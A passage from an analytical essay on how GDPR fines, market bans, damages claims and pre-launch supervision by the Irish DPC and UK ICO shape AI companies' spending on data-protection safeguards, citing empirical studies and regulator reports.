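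Neither argument fully accounts for the people who set the budget. The model treats the company as a single investor, but the company's managers may have left before a fine arrives. *Short Changing Compliance* argues that managers who receive company stock prefer not to disclose what they spend on compliance, because a large investment can reveal to investors that the company has a high risk of misconduct. Markets then cannot reward the spending, so managers neglect it. The paper adds that paying directors in stock weakens their oversight. *Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark* (Arlen, 2023) also argues that these conflicts, together with weak enforcement, undermine the deterrent effect of corporate liability, and it looks to directors' legal duties to obtain information as a remedy.

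### What studies of the GDPR show

Research offers some evidence that the GDPR changed what companies do, but the studies below mostly measure the effect of the whole regulation, not the separate effects of fines or of credit for safeguards. In *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for empirical research published between 1995 and March 2022 and found a scattered literature that legislators and lawyers seldom used. They thought the usual measures, such as surveys of public awareness and counts of cases and fines, gave only limited insight into how the law works.

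The clearest numbers concern how much data companies keep. ITPro's *GDPR costs are forcing firms to rethink data strategies* reports on a study in which EU companies cut the data they stored by just over a quarter, and their data processing by 15 percent, relative to similar companies in the United States. Storing less is itself a safeguard, because hackers cannot steal conversations that a company has deleted. But the companies may have been responding to the cost of compliance rather than the risk of a fine. The study estimated that compliance raised the cost of producing information by 4 percent.

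A study summarised by the University of East Anglia found that American companies subject to the GDPR were less likely to report a data breach after enforcement began. The fall seemed to come mainly from hacking and malware breaches, and the researchers suggested that the companies had invested more in security. Arlen's theory suggests that some companies may instead have looked less hard for breaches, or reported fewer of them, once a breach could lead to a European fine. The fall in hacking and malware breaches somewhat favours the researchers' explanation, since hackers often expose a breach themselves by demanding a ransom or selling the data.

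The first study treats American companies as a comparison group that the GDPR did not affect, but the second finds that it did affect some of them. CNIL (2025) raises this problem in a paper on the economics of the regulation. Many studies compare the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, which works only if the second group really is unaffected and the two would otherwise have followed parallel trends. Because companies elsewhere often adopt European rules, a clean comparison group is hard to find. If American companies also cut their data storage because of the GDPR, the true European reduction was larger than a quarter.

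*Cybersecurity*, from the French authority CNIL, also estimates that the GDPR's security and notification rules have prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of damage in the EU, for instance from identity theft. The wide range shows how uncertain the estimate is, and CNIL itself enforces those rules. The estimate also covers benefits to society, whereas a company setting its budget counts only the losses it would have had to pay for itself.

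Researchers can study enforcement more closely with cookie banners because they can observe compliance on thousands of websites. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) identified 287 enforcement cases, measured how many banners in each country lacked an option to reject cookies, and tested whether this correlated with official guidance and with the number of cases. Even a strong correlation would not prove that cases change behaviour, because an authority that brings many cases may also publish clearer guidance, and there are only about 30 countries to compare.

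Online advertising auctions, in which companies send data about a web user to bidders within a fraction of a second, offer a rough test of the model. The maximum fine is the same as elsewhere, but *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) finds widespread non-compliance and attributes it largely to weak enforcement. It suggests that before 2018 some companies may have rationally chosen to profit from breaking the law, because both the chance of enforcement and the maximum fine were low. According to the paper, compliance improved dramatically in many sectors after the GDPR raised the maximum, but not enough in advertising, where authorities took little action. This fits a model in which F has little effect while q stays near zero, though it is an interpretation and not a controlled comparison.

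### Losing the market, and paying the victims

An authority can stop a product long before it issues a fine. The Garante halted ChatGPT's use of Italian data ten days after the bug that exposed conversation titles, and issued the fine about nineteen months later. In 2024 the Irish authority ordered Meta to halt its AI tool over concerns about users' data (Euronews, 2025).

Suppose the AI company earns €500,000 a month in Europe and an order would keep it off the market for a year, costing it €6 million in revenue. If one infringement in twenty leads to such an order, cutting the chance of an infringement from 20 to 10 percent saves €30,000 a year on average. That is more than the €25,200 it saves in fines, even though an order is only half as likely as a fine. The saving would be smaller if the company avoided some costs while the service was down. Safeguards can also shorten the interruption,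 since authorities usually let a service return once the company has put the missing ones in place. A company that already has a working age check could demonstrate it within days, whereas a company without one would have to build it first.

People can claim damages whether or not an authority acts. In the Bulgarian tax agency case, hackers exposed the data of more than 6 million people, and several hundred sued. If 500 people each won the 1,000 leva (about €510) that one of them claimed, the agency would owe about €255,000. If a tenth of those affected each won that amount, it would owe about €306 million. Courts may award much less for distress alone, but the number of claimants matters more than the size of each award. *The European Union general data protection regulation* explains that the GDPR allows something close to class actions, which makes large numbers of claimants more likely.

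Safeguards that do not reduce a fine can still matter a lot in these cases. Test records and access logs can help the company prove that its security was appropriate, and if it succeeds, it owes nothing under the security rule.

### Supervision before launch

Companies that deal with Ireland's Data Protection Commission have another reason to prepare safeguards early, because the Commission may ask about them before a product reaches the market. It calls its approach a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", a voluntary arrangement in which it tries to influence a product's design before the product uses any personal data. Between 2021 and 2025 it discussed roughly 180 AI products and services with companies, and read thousands of pages of risk assessments and descriptions of technical and organisational measures. The Commission says most of this work ended in recommendations.

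Supervision reaches many more companies than enforcement does. The law firm William Fry's *A Record Breaking Year* reports that the Commission handled 1,222 supervisory engagements in 2025 and issued 15 final decisions. Of the engagements, 298 were with multinational technology companies. Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, writes that AI makes up a quarter of the Commission's engagement with companies, and generative AI 79 percent of that quarter.

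Dale Sunderland, one of the commissioners who head the authority, has said the purpose is to identify "red lines" before a launch and that companies have mostly accepted the recommendations, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime 'challenging'*. This is the regulator's own assessment and does not show how many companies would have made the same changes anyway.

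Transparency was the most common weakness, at issue in 72 percent of the supervision team's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies had a reason for saying little. For example, criminals could evade a fraud detection system if they knew how it worked. The Commission answered that explaining the use of data afterwards, however fully, does not make up for failing to explain it beforehand. Correcting the failure late can reduce the fine, but the company has still committed the infringement.

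The strongest example is the Data Protection Commission's *statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* of 4 December 2026. An AI agent that manages someone's email can read messages from friends and colleagues who don't know it exists. Several companies had planned to train their models on private messages that their agents or similar tools extracted. They promised not to after the Commission told them this would break the GDPR. Several also promised not to train on health data and other specially protected information, though talks on this continue.

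If those companies keep their word, the Commission has prevented, within weeks and without a fine, an infringement that could have affected millions of people. In the model, the Commission lowered p directly. The threat of a fine probably still helped, since an authority could treat ignoring such a clear warning as a sign of intent. The statement does not name the companies or explain how the Commission will check their promises, but it threatens further action if necessary.

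Britain has done something similar. In 2025 the ICO selected 11 developers of large AI models for supervision, based on their risk of infringement, market share and use of riskier training data. According to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026), ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have made or promised changes such as clearer information and tougher checks on their safeguards. The ICO is monitoring whether they follow through. It paused its work with the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation, still under way, into the Grok chatbot.

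Contacting a regulator early does not protect a company from a later fine. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Headlines from the DPC's Annual Report 2024* quotes the Irish Commission as saying that early contact gives no "carte blanche or advance approval". The EDPB's method also treats ordinary cooperation as neutral, so a company that follows every recommendation and still breaks the law is not guaranteed a lower fine. The main benefit to the company is the chance to correct a design while changes are still easy. Moving a training opt-out to the sign-up page might take a developer a few days before launch, whereas removing people's messages from a model already trained on them could require retraining it.

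Small companies benefit less from this. A start-up in Lisbon or Athens with 5,000 users is unlikely to have a regulator read its risk assessment before launch, and it is also unlikely to be fined. Demands from business customers may be a stronger reason for it to invest in safeguards. For example, a hospital that buys its chatbot is responsible for patients' data and can refuse to sign until the start-up shows who has access to the conversations.
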